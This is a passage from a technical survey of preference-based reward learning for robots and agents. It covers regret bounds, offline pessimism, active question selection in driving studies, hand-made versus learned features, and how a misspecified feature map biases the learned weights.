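The learner chooses policies using their average features φ(π), the expected value of φ(τ) when the robot follows π. For two policies π and π′ with difference δ = φ(π) − φ(π′), the uncertainty is u = √(δᵀV⁻¹δ), where V is the sum of δδᵀ over the past pairs of policies, plus a multiple of the identity matrix. A policy π remains a candidate if no other policy clearly beats it, meaning that ŵ·δ + γu ≥ 0 for every π′, where γ reflects the size of the confidence set. The learner then runs the two candidates with the largest u between them.

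Suppose the robot's estimated weights are −0.2 per minute and −1 per close pass, V has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, and γ = 2.

| Policy | Average minutes, close passes | Estimated score | Gap to the detour | γu against the detour | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5, 2 | −3.0 | 1.4 | 2.09 | yes |
| Middle | 6, 1 | −2.2 | 0.6 | 1.08 | yes |
| Detour | 8, 0 | −1.6 | – | – | yes |
| Slow | 10, 2 | −4.0 | 2.4 | 2.04 | no |

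The learner drops the slow policy because its gap is larger than the uncertainty can explain. Among the other three policies, u is 1.04 for the direct and detour pair and about 0.5 for the other two pairs, so the rater compares a direct run with a detour run. That pair differs most in close passes, the feature whose weight is least certain.

This rule also limits the regret. With high probability the best policy is a candidate, so its uncertainty against either chosen policy is at most the u of the chosen pair. The regret of the round is then at most 2γu, so a round with high regret must also be informative. As with single labels, the sum of the squares of u grows at most logarithmically, which gives a √N bound on the total regret.

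The value γ = 2 is only for illustration. For two features, B = 1, 95% confidence and 1,000 comparisons, the paper's formula gives a γ of about 225, so the learner would keep almost every policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reuses this confidence set and much of the proof to correct a reward function that a designer has already written.

### Average features and average preferences

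Pacchiano and colleagues also define a preference between policies as σ(w·(φ(π₁) − φ(π₂))), which applies the logistic curve to the weighted difference between the policies' average features. But the rater compares episodes, so the rate at which episodes from π₁ win is the average of σ over pairs of episodes. Because σ is curved, the two numbers differ, and they can even give opposite rankings of the two policies.

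A steady policy that always takes 8 minutes and never passes close to anyone always scores −1.6. A risky policy always takes 5 minutes. Nine times out of ten it has no close passes and scores −1, but one time in ten it meets a crowd, makes 10 close passes and scores −11. Its average score is −2. By the paper's definition, the rater prefers the steady policy with probability σ(0.4) = 0.60. In actual comparisons between runs, the steady policy wins only 0.9 × σ(−0.6) + 0.1 × σ(9.4) = 42% of the time. The steady policy is almost certain to win against the rare bad run, but its probability of winning can't exceed 1, so an even lower score for that run would barely change the result.

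The main regret bounds hold under either definition, because the learner fits ŵ to the episodes the rater actually saw and regret is measured in expected scores. The secondary claim that the policy with the highest expected score is also the most preferred can fail when preference is defined by real win rates.

Another drawback of using average features is that two policies with the same averages have u = 0, so the algorithm assigns no value to comparing them, even if their individual episodes differ a lot and the rater's answer would be informative. The proof also requires showing that the episodes the rater saw cover roughly the same directions as the policies' averages. This step contributes more than half of the 225 above.

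### The regret bounds

When the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, the regret bound is of order κd√N, ignoring logarithms, and its dependence on d and N is nearly the best possible. A remark in the paper replaces κ with √κ, but the theorem doesn't support this, since its confidence width still contains κ√d. The constants are also large. With two features, B = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is vacuous below about 5 million comparisons.

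When the dynamics are unknown, the theorem gives

κd√N + (H²√(SA) + H^(3/2)·S√A)·√(dN).

The abstract gives different bounds for both cases. The term for learning the dynamics is √(Hd) times the corresponding term for single labels, and the √H in that ratio is the factor that seems to be missing from the earlier proof. On a grid with 150 cells, 4 actions, 30 steps and two features, this term alone is about 100,000·√N. Hiring more raters wouldn't reduce it. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) points out that several opinions on the same pair of episodes still come from one interaction with the environment.

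The difference between two scores can be twice as large as either score, so the curvature constant κ is about e^(2B) instead of e^B. Pacchiano and colleagues overlook this and define κ over single episodes. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* uses the larger range, which puts κ above 22,000 for scores of up to 5, compared with 150 for labels.

That is a worst case, and it doesn't reflect an advantage of comparisons. Answers are most informative when the difference between the two policies' scores is near 0, and that difference approaches 0 as both policies approach the best one. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) describes removing the exponential factor from the leading term as an open problem for general reward functions, and tackles it with a localised analysis instead of worst-case curvature.

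The algorithm is also impractical, because finding the most uncertain pair of policies is computationally intractable even in small environments, as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) explain in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They instead draw random weights around ŵ, with more spread where there are fewer data, and give them to an ordinary reinforcement learning solver. The rater then compares a run of the resulting policy with a run of the previous round's policy. For additive features, the regret is of order √(κd³N). This is smaller than κd√N by a factor of √(κ/d), which is about 86 for κ = 22,000 and three features. The regret counts only the policies that the rater compares, not what the solver does in the environment to find them.

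*Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) makes the same improvement from κ to √κ for one-step choices scored by a neural network. Other work measures regret differently. Preference regret is the probability that the best policy would beat the learner's policies, minus the ½ expected between equal policies, so it can't exceed ½ per round however large the gap in scores. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adopts this measure and explains that earlier work did so to avoid a factor exponential in the largest reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) has that aim in its title. For B ≤ 1, Pacchiano and colleagues show that their versions of the two regrets agree up to a constant factor. For larger scores the two can differ widely, since a gap of 10 adds 10 to the regret measured in scores but less than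 ½ to the preference regret.

### When the comparisons already exist

Often the learner has only a fixed set of n comparisons and can't request more. Weights that fit this data well may still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this using an example with four options, a first weight of −1 and a second weight of 0.1.

| Option | Features | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
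| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between options 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The first weight therefore depends on a single comparison, between options 2 and 3. There is a 27% chance that the rater prefers option 2. In that case, the fit makes the first weight positive, and the learner picks option 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 compared with option 4. More comparisons of options 1 and 2 never correct the error.

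Yet the usual measure of error is very small. If the first weight is wrong by 2, only one comparison out of n is affected, so with n = 10,001 this adds only 0.02 to the root mean square error over the data. The measure describes how well the weights explain the pairs in the data, but the two episodes in a pair rarely differ in the feature that the new policy depends on.

Zhu and colleagues respond with pessimism, which subtracts uncertainty where optimism would add it. The pessimistic value of a policy is

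ŵ·(φ(π) − v) − f·√((φ(π) − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ(π) − v)),

where Σ is the average of ψψᵀ over the data, f is the width of the confidence set and v is a reference feature vector. This is the policy's lowest score relative to v for any weights in the confidence set. With v = (0, 0), options 1 and 2 get a penalty that doesn't shrink as n grows, while the penalty on option 4 falls like 1/√n. The learner therefore ends up with option 4. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the plain fit kept producing bad policies and the loss of the pessimistic one shrank. The theoretical penalty is far more cautious. Even if the unspecified constant in f is 1, the learner would stay with option 3 until it had tens of millions of comparisons.

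Pessimism protects the learner from doing worse than its reference v, so it helps little when v is a bad choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here is (1, 0), since option 2 appears in every comparison. But one answer can't establish that option 3 or 4 beats option 2, so the pessimistic learner would always pick option 1 or 2. It would lose at least 1 every time, which is worse than the plain fit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees good results only against policies whose difference from v is covered by the data.

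Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to general reward functions, including neural networks. They keep every reward function that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one, and choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference. If the dynamics are unknown, they do the same for the transition probabilities. The planning step is computationally hard in general. Training pipelines for language models often use a cruder safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for this penalty.

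How much the data must cover depends on how they were collected. Suppose a target policy always takes one action, and the policy that produced the data took that action half the time at each of 30 steps. The data cover each step well, but only about one recorded run in a billion matches the whole target run. Zhan and colleagues prove that single-step coverage isn't enough in general, even when the reward is a sum over steps. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that single-step coverage is enough for such rewards, with an error of order H²/√n when coverage is good, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

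The results are compatible because Ren and Xie assume that a policy without memory collected the data, while Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of trajectories. For example, a robot might choose twice between a shortcut and a detour, with exactly one of each in every recorded run. Both options appear at both steps, but the comparisons only reveal whether the rater prefers the detour first or second, not whether two detours would be better than one. A policy that chose at random each time would also have produced runs with two detours.

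The positive result requires sums over steps. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of 2^H labelled runs if a run counts as good only when every step succeeds and the learner doesn't know what makes a step succeed. A designer who can measure whether any step failed can avoid this problem by adding that measurement to the feature map.

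## Learning a driver's preferences from hand-made features

Roboticists usually write the feature map by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did so for a driving simulator in which the algorithm learned from a person's driving instead of their judgements. The simulated car always travels at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five features record which lane the car is in, counting the verge on each side as a lane, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which ranged from driving considerately to hitting as many cars as possible.

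Their algorithm can imitate a driver without identifying the driver's weights. Let μ(π) be the vector of average discounted feature totals under policy π, so that the policy's value under weights w is w·μ(π). If μ(π) is within a distance ε of the driver's own average, the policy's value is within ε of the driver's for every w of length at most 1. The algorithm finds the weights under which the driver beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, trains a policy to maximise the reward those weights define, and repeats this until the margin is at most ε. In the crashing style, the driver was in a collision 12% of the time and the learned policy 13%. The weights are less reliable. For the style that keeps to the middle lane and ignores other cars, the weight on collisions came out slightly positive, which means the learned reward slightly favoured crashing.

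Demonstrations don't always show what people want, because many people can't operate a robot arm well enough and even a good driver may want a machine to drive differently. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

### Five features and a belief about their weights

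Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, replaced the demonstration with comparisons. The rater watches two short simulated drives in the same traffic and picks the better one. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, lists five features. At each moment of a drive, the software computes:

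- closeness to the edge of the road, c₁·exp(−c₂d²), where d is the distance to the edge and c₁ and c₂ are constants;
- closeness to the boundary of the lane, with a similar formula;
- the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, (v − v_max)²;
- how well the car's heading matches the direction of the road, as the dot product of the two directions;
- closeness to the other car, as a bell-shaped function stretched along that car's direction of travel, so that a gap in front or behind must be longer than a gap at the side to count as equally safe.

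Adding up each quantity over the drive gives φ(τ), so all five features are additive.

The learner starts with a uniform belief over all weight vectors of length at most 1 and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the software approximates it with weight vectors sampled by the Metropolis algorithm, a random-walk method. To speed up the sampling, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* replaces the logistic function with min(1, exp(w·ψ)), where w is the weight vector and ψ is the features of the chosen drive minus those of the other. This function equals 1 for weights consistent with the answer and gets smaller the more strongly the weights favor the other drive.

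The learner also has to choose which two drives to show. Sadigh and colleagues pick the pair whose answer should eliminate the most of the belief. If the rater chooses drive A, the volume removed is the average of 1 − P(A|w) over the current belief. Since the learner can't know the answer in advance, it counts the smaller of the two possible removals:

min{E[1 − P(A|w)], E[1 − P(B|w)]}.

An optimiser then searches for the pair that maximises this number. It varies the starting positions, the other car's actions, and the steering and acceleration in both drives, so every question consists of drives the car could physically make.

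### Simulated raters and real ones

Sadigh tested the method on a simulated rater with hidden weights and measured success by the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones. This average starts near 0 and reaches 1 when they point the same way. The method did better than two alternatives. One drew two weight vectors from the current belief and showed the best drive for each, and the other picked the most informative question from a fixed set instead of constructing a new one. After 200 comparisons, the belief was concentrated near the true weights.

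The thesis reports t statistics of 122 and 35 for these differences. They come from 2,000 paired readings, many probably taken in succession from the same runs, so there is less independent evidence than these values suggest.

The advantage of constructing questions also depends on the task. When Sadigh allowed questions about any difference in features, even one that no two real drives could produce, choosing good questions still helped but constructing new ones no longer did. A fixed set can cover five feature differences fairly well, but covering all possible steering and acceleration sequences is much harder.

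In the study with real people, each participant answered only 10 questions, and the learner began from a reference distribution instead of a uniform one. A person's true weights are unknown, so Sadigh compared the best drive under the learned weights with drives from slightly and heavily altered weights. Participants rated the drives on a seven-point scale and preferred the one from the learned weights.

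However, most participants ended up with very similar weights. The study therefore shows that the method can find driving that people like, but not that it can find how drivers' preferences differ. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator. The shared starting distribution may also have contributed, since ten answers can't change it very much.

### Why information gain replaced volume removal

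In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in volume removal. Under the logistic model, showing the rater the same drive twice always counts as an optimal question.

To see why, suppose half of the learner's belief is on a cautious driver and half on a hurried one.

| Pair of drives | Cautious driver picks A | Hurried driver picks A | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
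|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nearly alike | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| A squeezes past, B brakes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| A crashes, B does not | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The two possible removals always add up to 1, so the smaller can't exceed 0.5. Any pair reaches that maximum if the learner considers both answers equally likely, whether it is unsure about the rater's weights or about how the rater will break a tie.

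Information gain separates the two:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the rater's weights. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, so the learner can't predict the answer but the rater finds it easy. A pair of identical drives scores 0, the lowest possible value. The calculation takes about as long as volume removal.

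Volume removal had worked in practice because the optimiser usually stopped at a local optimum before reaching the useless global one. That global optimum is useless only under the logistic formula. If min(1, exp(w·ψ)) replaces the formula in the objective as well as in the sampling, comparing two identical drives removes nothing, because both answers get a value of 1 under every w.

In simulations of four tasks with 100 random weight vectors, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal. Fifteen people then tried both methods in the driving simulator and a ball-tossing one, and twelve did so with a real Fetch robot, a mobile base with one arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned with information gain.

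Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rank the features by importance before answering the questions, to make their answers more consistent. This probably also encouraged participants to judge by the listed features, so the study is a better test of question selection than of the features.

The same paper gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the learner stops when no question is useful enough to outweigh its penalty.

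A question chosen for information gain can be easy to answer and still show strange driving. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. In one drive the car repeatedly crashes into another car, and in the alternative it drives off the road and starts reversing. The answer is informative about the weights on collisions and lane-keeping, but neither drive is anything like what a driver would want. Katz and colleagues instead show the best drives for two weight vectors that are both plausible and far apart. This resembles one of the alternatives that Sadigh's method had outperformed, but it guarantees that some possible driver would want each drive.

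### Learning only the weights that matter

Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that some of this uncertainty is not worth removing, because different weights often lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose between the direct, middle and detour routes from the previous section. One rater has weights of −0.2 per minute and −1 per close pass, and another has −0.2 and −2. Both prefer the detour. Asking whether it is worth 7 extra minutes to avoid one close pass would help tell these raters apart, since the first would accept the delay 40% of the time and the second 65%. The question therefore has positive information gain, even though the answer can't change the route.

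Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two weight vectors are in their consequences, such as the answers they predict or how they rank a set of trajectories. The learner picks the question that maximizes the expected similarity, under f, between two weight vectors drawn at random from its updated belief. Further questions have no value if the remaining weight vectors all behave alike, even if the weights themselves differ widely.

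This matters most when the robot learns in one setting and works in another. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues used a simulated Sawyer arm to collect comparisons about where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, but the learned preferences had to work on a different arm, a Jaco. Questions chosen with f led to better predictions on the Jaco than questions chosen by information gain. Across their experiments, all of which used simulated raters, they report improvements of up to 85%.

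The method depends on knowing where the robot will be used. If the delivery robot later moves to a building where avoiding one close pass takes 7 extra minutes, the question it skipped becomes important.

Ellis and colleagues also mention that information gain has no known performance guarantee. The 2019 paper claimed one, but its proof assumes a fixed set of questions, while in practice each question depends on the earlier answers.

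### What common robot features can express

Hand-made features are easy to read, but their formulas rule out some preferences before the rater answers any questions. The first four rows below use formulas from Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 driving experiments. The last two rows give typical measurements for a robot arm.

| Feature | Typical formula | What its weight can express | What it cannot express |
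|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a lane centre | average of exp(−30d²), for the nearest lane | how strictly to keep to a lane | which lane to prefer |
| Distance to another car | average of exp(−7x² − 3y²), for sideways distance x and lengthwise distance y | how much to avoid the other car | whether to be in front of it or behind it |
| Speed | average of (v − 1)² | how strictly to keep to a speed of 1 | a preferred speed of 0.8 |
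| Heading | average of cos θ, for the angle θ to the road | how closely to follow the road | whether one sharp swerve is worse than a long gentle drift |
| Effort | sum of squared joint speeds | how much to avoid fast movement | which joint should do the work |
| Tilt of a carried cup | average angle from vertical | how upright to keep the cup | that one large tilt is worse than many small ones |

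The problem in the last row could cause a real accident. Tipping the cup by 90 degrees for one step of a 30-step movement spills the drink, but gives the same average tilt, 3 degrees, as holding the cup 3 degrees off vertical throughout. The maximum tilt would distinguish the two movements, but it isn't additive over steps, so using it makes planning harder.

### Is a weighted sum too rigid?

Much of this rigidity comes from the choice of features, not from adding them up. For example, giving the learner v as a second speed feature lets it represent any preferred speed. With weights a on v and b on (v − 1)², where b is negative, the best speed is 1 − a/(2b). Weights of a = −0.4 and b = −1 give a best speed of 0.8.

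However, adding all squares and pairwise products turns 4 measurements into 14 features and 15 measurements into 135, and the rater has to answer enough questions to determine all the weights.

In 2020, Bıyık and colleagues kept a short list of features but replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Under this model, episodes with similar features are likely to have similar scores, and scores don't have to rise or fall steadily with any feature. The researchers also worked out how to choose questions by information gain for this model.

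They tested it on a Fetch robot playing a version of mini-golf. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the two features. Ten people each assigned different scores to eight targets, whose locations the robot did not know. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest on the boundary of the possible shots, so it can never give the highest value to a target in the middle.

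Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods and 5 more as a test. They also rated each method's final shot from 1 to 9.

| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |

With 5 test questions for each of 10 people, the difference between 74% and 62% is only 6 answers out of 50. The ratings are more convincing because they show that the flexible model improved the robot's behavior. About half of the improvement over the weighted sum came from the Gaussian process and half from choosing the questions well.

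However, the task was hard for the weighted sum. The study did not test a version with five features (speed, angle, their squares and their product), which would have let the weights make any combination of speed and angle the single best shot. In simulations where the true score was a weighted sum, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

The Gaussian process also has practical drawbacks. It needs a lot of computation when there are many features, so someone still has to choose a short list. The learned function doesn't state how much of one feature makes up for a loss in another. A designer can at least plot the whole function with two features, but not with ten. For episodes unlike any in the comparisons, the predicted score drifts back towards a default value, whereas a weighted sum continues the trend it has learned.

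### Learning an extra feature

Katz and colleagues kept the weighted sum but added a learned feature to four hand-made driving features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding the other car. A small neural network computed the fifth feature from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. They trained the network and all five weights together to predict the rater's choices.

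Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 175 questions. Katz and colleagues used 70 of each driver's answers for training, 30 to choose among 40 training runs, and 75 for testing. The extra feature improved the predictions by 2% to 21% for fourteen drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the original four features had already predicted best.

With only the hand-made features, the best drive was almost the same for fourteen of the fifteen people, which repeats Sadigh's finding. The features are probably the main explanation, rather than a shared starting distribution or too few answers, because each person had answered 100 questions from a uniform starting belief. The collision feature, for example, is already at 82% of its maximum when the other car is directly alongside in the next lane, so ordinary overtaking scores nearly as badly as a crash. With the learned feature, the drives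 varied more, and all but one still stayed on the road and avoided the other car.

The network needs a lot of data. It adds 601 adjustable numbers to the original four weights, and 70 comparisons provide at most 70 bits of information. Choosing among 40 training runs reduces the risk of overfitting (learning accidents of the training data) but requires another 30 answers.

The weights also become harder to interpret. For some drivers, the learned feature favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-made heading feature cancelled this out, so that weight no longer measured how much the driver cared about heading. Katz and colleagues had to plot the learned feature with most of its inputs held constant to find out what it did.

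For one driver, such a plot showed that the feature was highest just to the left of the other car, which could mean that the driver preferred to keep up with traffic. But the feature had the same value in front of that car as behind it, because the network received only the distance between the cars. When Katz and colleagues added an input based on the cars' relative positions and speeds, the plot showed that this driver preferred to be in front. A learned feature can combine the robot's measurements in new ways, but neither it nor a Gaussian process can make up for a measurement that the robot lacks. Both also have trouble with a listed feature that the teacher neglected.

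### What recent work still assumes

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) lets the rater move a slider between two drives to show how strongly they prefer one, but it still models the score as a weighted sum of hand-designed features.

Much of the newer work discussed in earlier sections also estimates a single set of weights on a given list of features. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2025), Liu and colleagues (2026) and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) improve how a learner explores or reduce the interaction it needs, but they keep this setup. Estimating a single set of weights also assumes that the rater's priorities stay the same from the first question to the last. A driver who becomes more cautious after watching several simulated crashes would violate that assumption even if the list of features were perfect.

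As in the grid experiment of Elahi and colleagues (2025), the randomly simulated raters in the 2019 driving experiments had weights on exactly the features the learner knew. Such experiments can show how quickly a learner finds the weights, but not whether those features are the ones that matter to real people.

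## When the rater cares about something the features leave out

Every guarantee so far assumes that some weight vector w reproduces the rater's judgements. If the rater cares about how loud an episode is and the feature map doesn't measure that, there may be no such vector. Statisticians call this misspecification. Collecting more answers doesn't fix it, and sometimes the answers don't reveal the problem.

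### Three small failures

Suppose two deliveries take equally long and have the same number of close passes, but one of the robots has a loud motor. The rater prefers the quiet run with probability 0.88. The feature difference ψ is zero, so w·ψ is 0 for every w, and the model predicts 0.5. Its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual answer, is then 0.693 nats per comparison. A model that included motor noise as a feature would average 0.367 nats. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce the excess of about 0.33 nats.

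A designer who looked only at the loss might think the rater was inconsistent. The designer could check this by asking the rater to compare the same two runs several times, since a rater who was guessing would pick each run about half the time.

Now suppose speed is the only feature, and the true score is speed minus twice the noise. In all the recorded runs noise equals speed, so the true score is speed − 2 × speed, and the learner gives speed a weight of −1. This weight predicts the rater's answers about those runs perfectly, so no test on them could reveal a problem. But if the robot is then fitted with a silent motor, the rater will want it to move fast, and the learned weight will still make it move slowly. If noise were c times speed in the recorded runs, the learned weight would be 1 − 2c, which has the right sign for the silent robot only when c is below ½.

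The last case involves an interaction between two parts of a run. A rater wants the robot to leave a room by the door it entered. Write LR for a run that enters on the left and leaves on the right. With additive features, each score is a part for entering plus a part for leaving, so

score(LL) + score(RR) = score(LR) + score(RL).

No weights can rank both matching runs (LL and RR) above both non-matching runs (LR and RL). If the rater compares every matching run with every non-matching run equally often, the best fit gives each door a weight of zero because the evidence cancels out. For example, preferring LL to LR is evidence for leaving on the left, and preferring RR to RL is equally strong evidence against it.

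Even a set of indicators for every state, action and step can fail here. If all four runs pass through the same spot at the same step, they consist of the same four half-runs, and the equation still holds. Adding a "same door" feature fixes the problem, but the planner must then track which door the robot used.

### Where the estimate settles

With more and more data, the estimate converges to the best-fitting weights, the ones with the lowest average log loss on the kind of comparisons the rater saw. They satisfy

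E[(p − σ(w·ψ))ψ] = 0,

where p is the rater's true probability of preferring the first episode in a pair. The weights therefore get the average features of the chosen episodes right, even if they predict many individual choices badly. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) uses the apt term "least false values" for such estimates.

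The choice of comparisons affects how quickly the learner finds w. When the features leave out something the rater cares about, it also affects which w the learner finds. With the same rater, the learner gives speed a weight of −1 if the fleet's noise equals its speed, and +0.6 if the fleet is quieter, with c = 0.2.

A Bayesian learner does not detect this. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that the learner's belief concentrates near the points in the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here means the best-fitting weights. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves that for a class of models that includes logistic regression, the belief approaches a bell curve whose width shrinks like 1/√n. That theorem applies directly to the speed example because the model is correct on the recorded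 runs. If the compared runs differ by one unit of speed, the standard deviation of the weight is 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.023 after 10,000. The rater's true weight on speed is +1, which is about 9 standard deviations from the estimate after 100 comparisons and 89 after 10,000.

The posterior's spread describes uncertainty about which weights fit best, assuming the model is right. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains that when the model is misspecified, the spread can be wrong even as a measure of that uncertainty, because it no longer matches how much the estimate would vary between datasets. A learner that stops asking questions when it expects little information from them would also stop here, confident in the wrong weight.

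Some preferences cannot be reproduced with any set of features. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers to a prompt, where a and b share a trait that c and d lack. People usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. No scores can reproduce this cycle, even with a separate feature for each answer. When an answer with the trait is compared with one without it, the log-odds favour the answer with the trait by about 0.32 on average. But the best-fitting scores are on average about 0.07 lower for answers with the trait.

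The fitted scores can contradict the average log-odds because the fit matches probabilities. One preference of 98% contributes 3.9 to the average log-odds, but as a probability it is only 0.48 above an even split. Answers with the trait win just 48% of the mixed comparisons, so the fitted scores agree with the win rate, which is also a reasonable summary of the data.

### Why unrelated weights shrink

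In logistic regression, unlike ordinary linear regression, leaving out a variable can bias the weights of the others even if it is uncorrelated with them. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give a medical example in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10. The patients also differ widely in a characteristic unrelated to who gets the treatment. For one patient the treatment raises the probability of the outcome from 0.047 to 0.332, and for another from 0.881 to 0.987. But many patients are so likely or unlikely to have the outcome that the treatment hardly changes their probability. If the analyst ignores the characteristic and averages the probabilities before calculating the odds ratio, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

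The same thing happens to the delivery robot. Suppose two runs differ by one close pass, which lowers the true score by 1. Noise, which the map omits, adds either 3 or −3 with equal probability to the difference in scores. The rater then prefers the run without the close pass with probability (σ(4) + σ(−2))/2 = 0.55, and the learner infers a weight of −0.20 instead of −1.

If noise varies equally in all comparisons, the other weights shrink by a similar factor, so the exchange rates between features stay roughly the same. But suppose the rater judges close passes in a busy hall, where noise varies, and delays in an empty corridor, where it doesn't. The weight on minutes stays at −0.2, while the weight on close passes shrinks to −0.2. The robot would then accept only one extra minute to avoid a close pass, although the rater would accept five.

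*Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) describes how this shrinkage grows with the omitted variable's variance and weight, and vanishes if either is zero. The shrunken estimate can also look more precise than the correct one. In *Effects of Omitting Non-confounding Predictors From General Relative-Risk Models for Binary Outcomes* (2019), Cologne, Furukawa and colleagues simulated disease studies in which the true weight of radiation exposure was 0.405. The median estimate was 0.315 (standard deviation 0.071) when they left out a strong risk factor unrelated to the exposure, and 0.403 (standard deviation 0.087) when they included it.

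### What happens to the regret guarantees

The proof by Chatterji and colleagues that regret grows like √N relies on an inequality that must hold for every trajectory:

|σ(w·φ(τ)) − σ(ŵ·φ(τ))| ≤ √κ·β·u(τ).

Here w is the rater's true weight vector. If no such vector exists, the bonus on the right may not cover the agent's error, and the agent may no longer be optimistic about the best policy. The proof that the bonuses shrink still holds, so the agent loses its incentive to try other policies while its estimate of the best one may still be too low. In the comparison algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, the same error can remove the best policy from the list of candidates.

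Suppose a loud policy and a quiet policy have the same features, but the rater calls 50% of the loud policy's episodes good and 88% of the quiet policy's. An agent that settles on the loud policy will get, on average, 380 fewer good labels per 1,000 episodes than it would with the quiet one, for as long as it runs.

Theorists have studied such failures most closely in linear bandits, where an agent repeatedly picks one of k actions and receives a noisy numerical reward whose average should be a weighted sum of known features. Each action is like a complete episode, with nothing to learn except the reward. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, study regret, the reward lost by not always picking the best action. They prove that any algorithm with regret of order d√N on every truly linear problem, for d features and N rounds, must have regret proportional to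 N on some problem where only one action's reward departs from the linear formula.

Their proof starts with a linear problem that has about √N inferior actions. Over a million rounds there might be 1,000 of them, and a regret of 5,000 would allow about 5,000 inferior choices. So the algorithm tries at least one inferior action no more than about five times on average. If only that action's reward is changed, so that it becomes the best action, the algorithm still has a fair chance of behaving as before because it tries that action so rarely. It then misses the best action in nearly every round. So an algorithm that uses features to avoid trying every action can't also be reliable when the features misdescribe one action.

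Misspecification can be just as harmful with only two actions. Ghosh and colleagues consider a single feature that equals 1 for the first action and 2 for the second. Suppose their average rewards are −1 and −0.5. Data from either action lead to a negative estimate of the weight, so the model predicts that the second action is twice as bad as the first. An algorithm that acts on this prediction keeps choosing the first action, even though its average reward is lower.

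They propose testing the linear formula before relying on it. The algorithm tries d + 1 actions k times each, fits the weights to the first d, and checks whether they predict the reward of the last one. If they don't, it ignores the features and treats every action separately. On data from a Yahoo search-ranking competition, which they grouped into 500 actions with 50 features, the test missed the misfit with 10 tries per action but detected it with 70, which took up the first 3,570 rounds. The test also tends to miss a departure that affects only a few actions. The fallback wouldn't help an agent that chooses whole episodes, because there are far too many action sequences to treat separately.

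If the formula is slightly wrong everywhere, the loss is limited but grows with the number of features. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, suppose that some weights predict every action's reward to within ε. They select a small set of informative actions and fit the weights to their rewards. The prediction for any other action combines these measurements, and in the worst case their errors add up to about ε√d, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, ε = 0.01 and no measurement noise, the method finds an action within about 0.3 of the best after measuring fewer than 650 actions.

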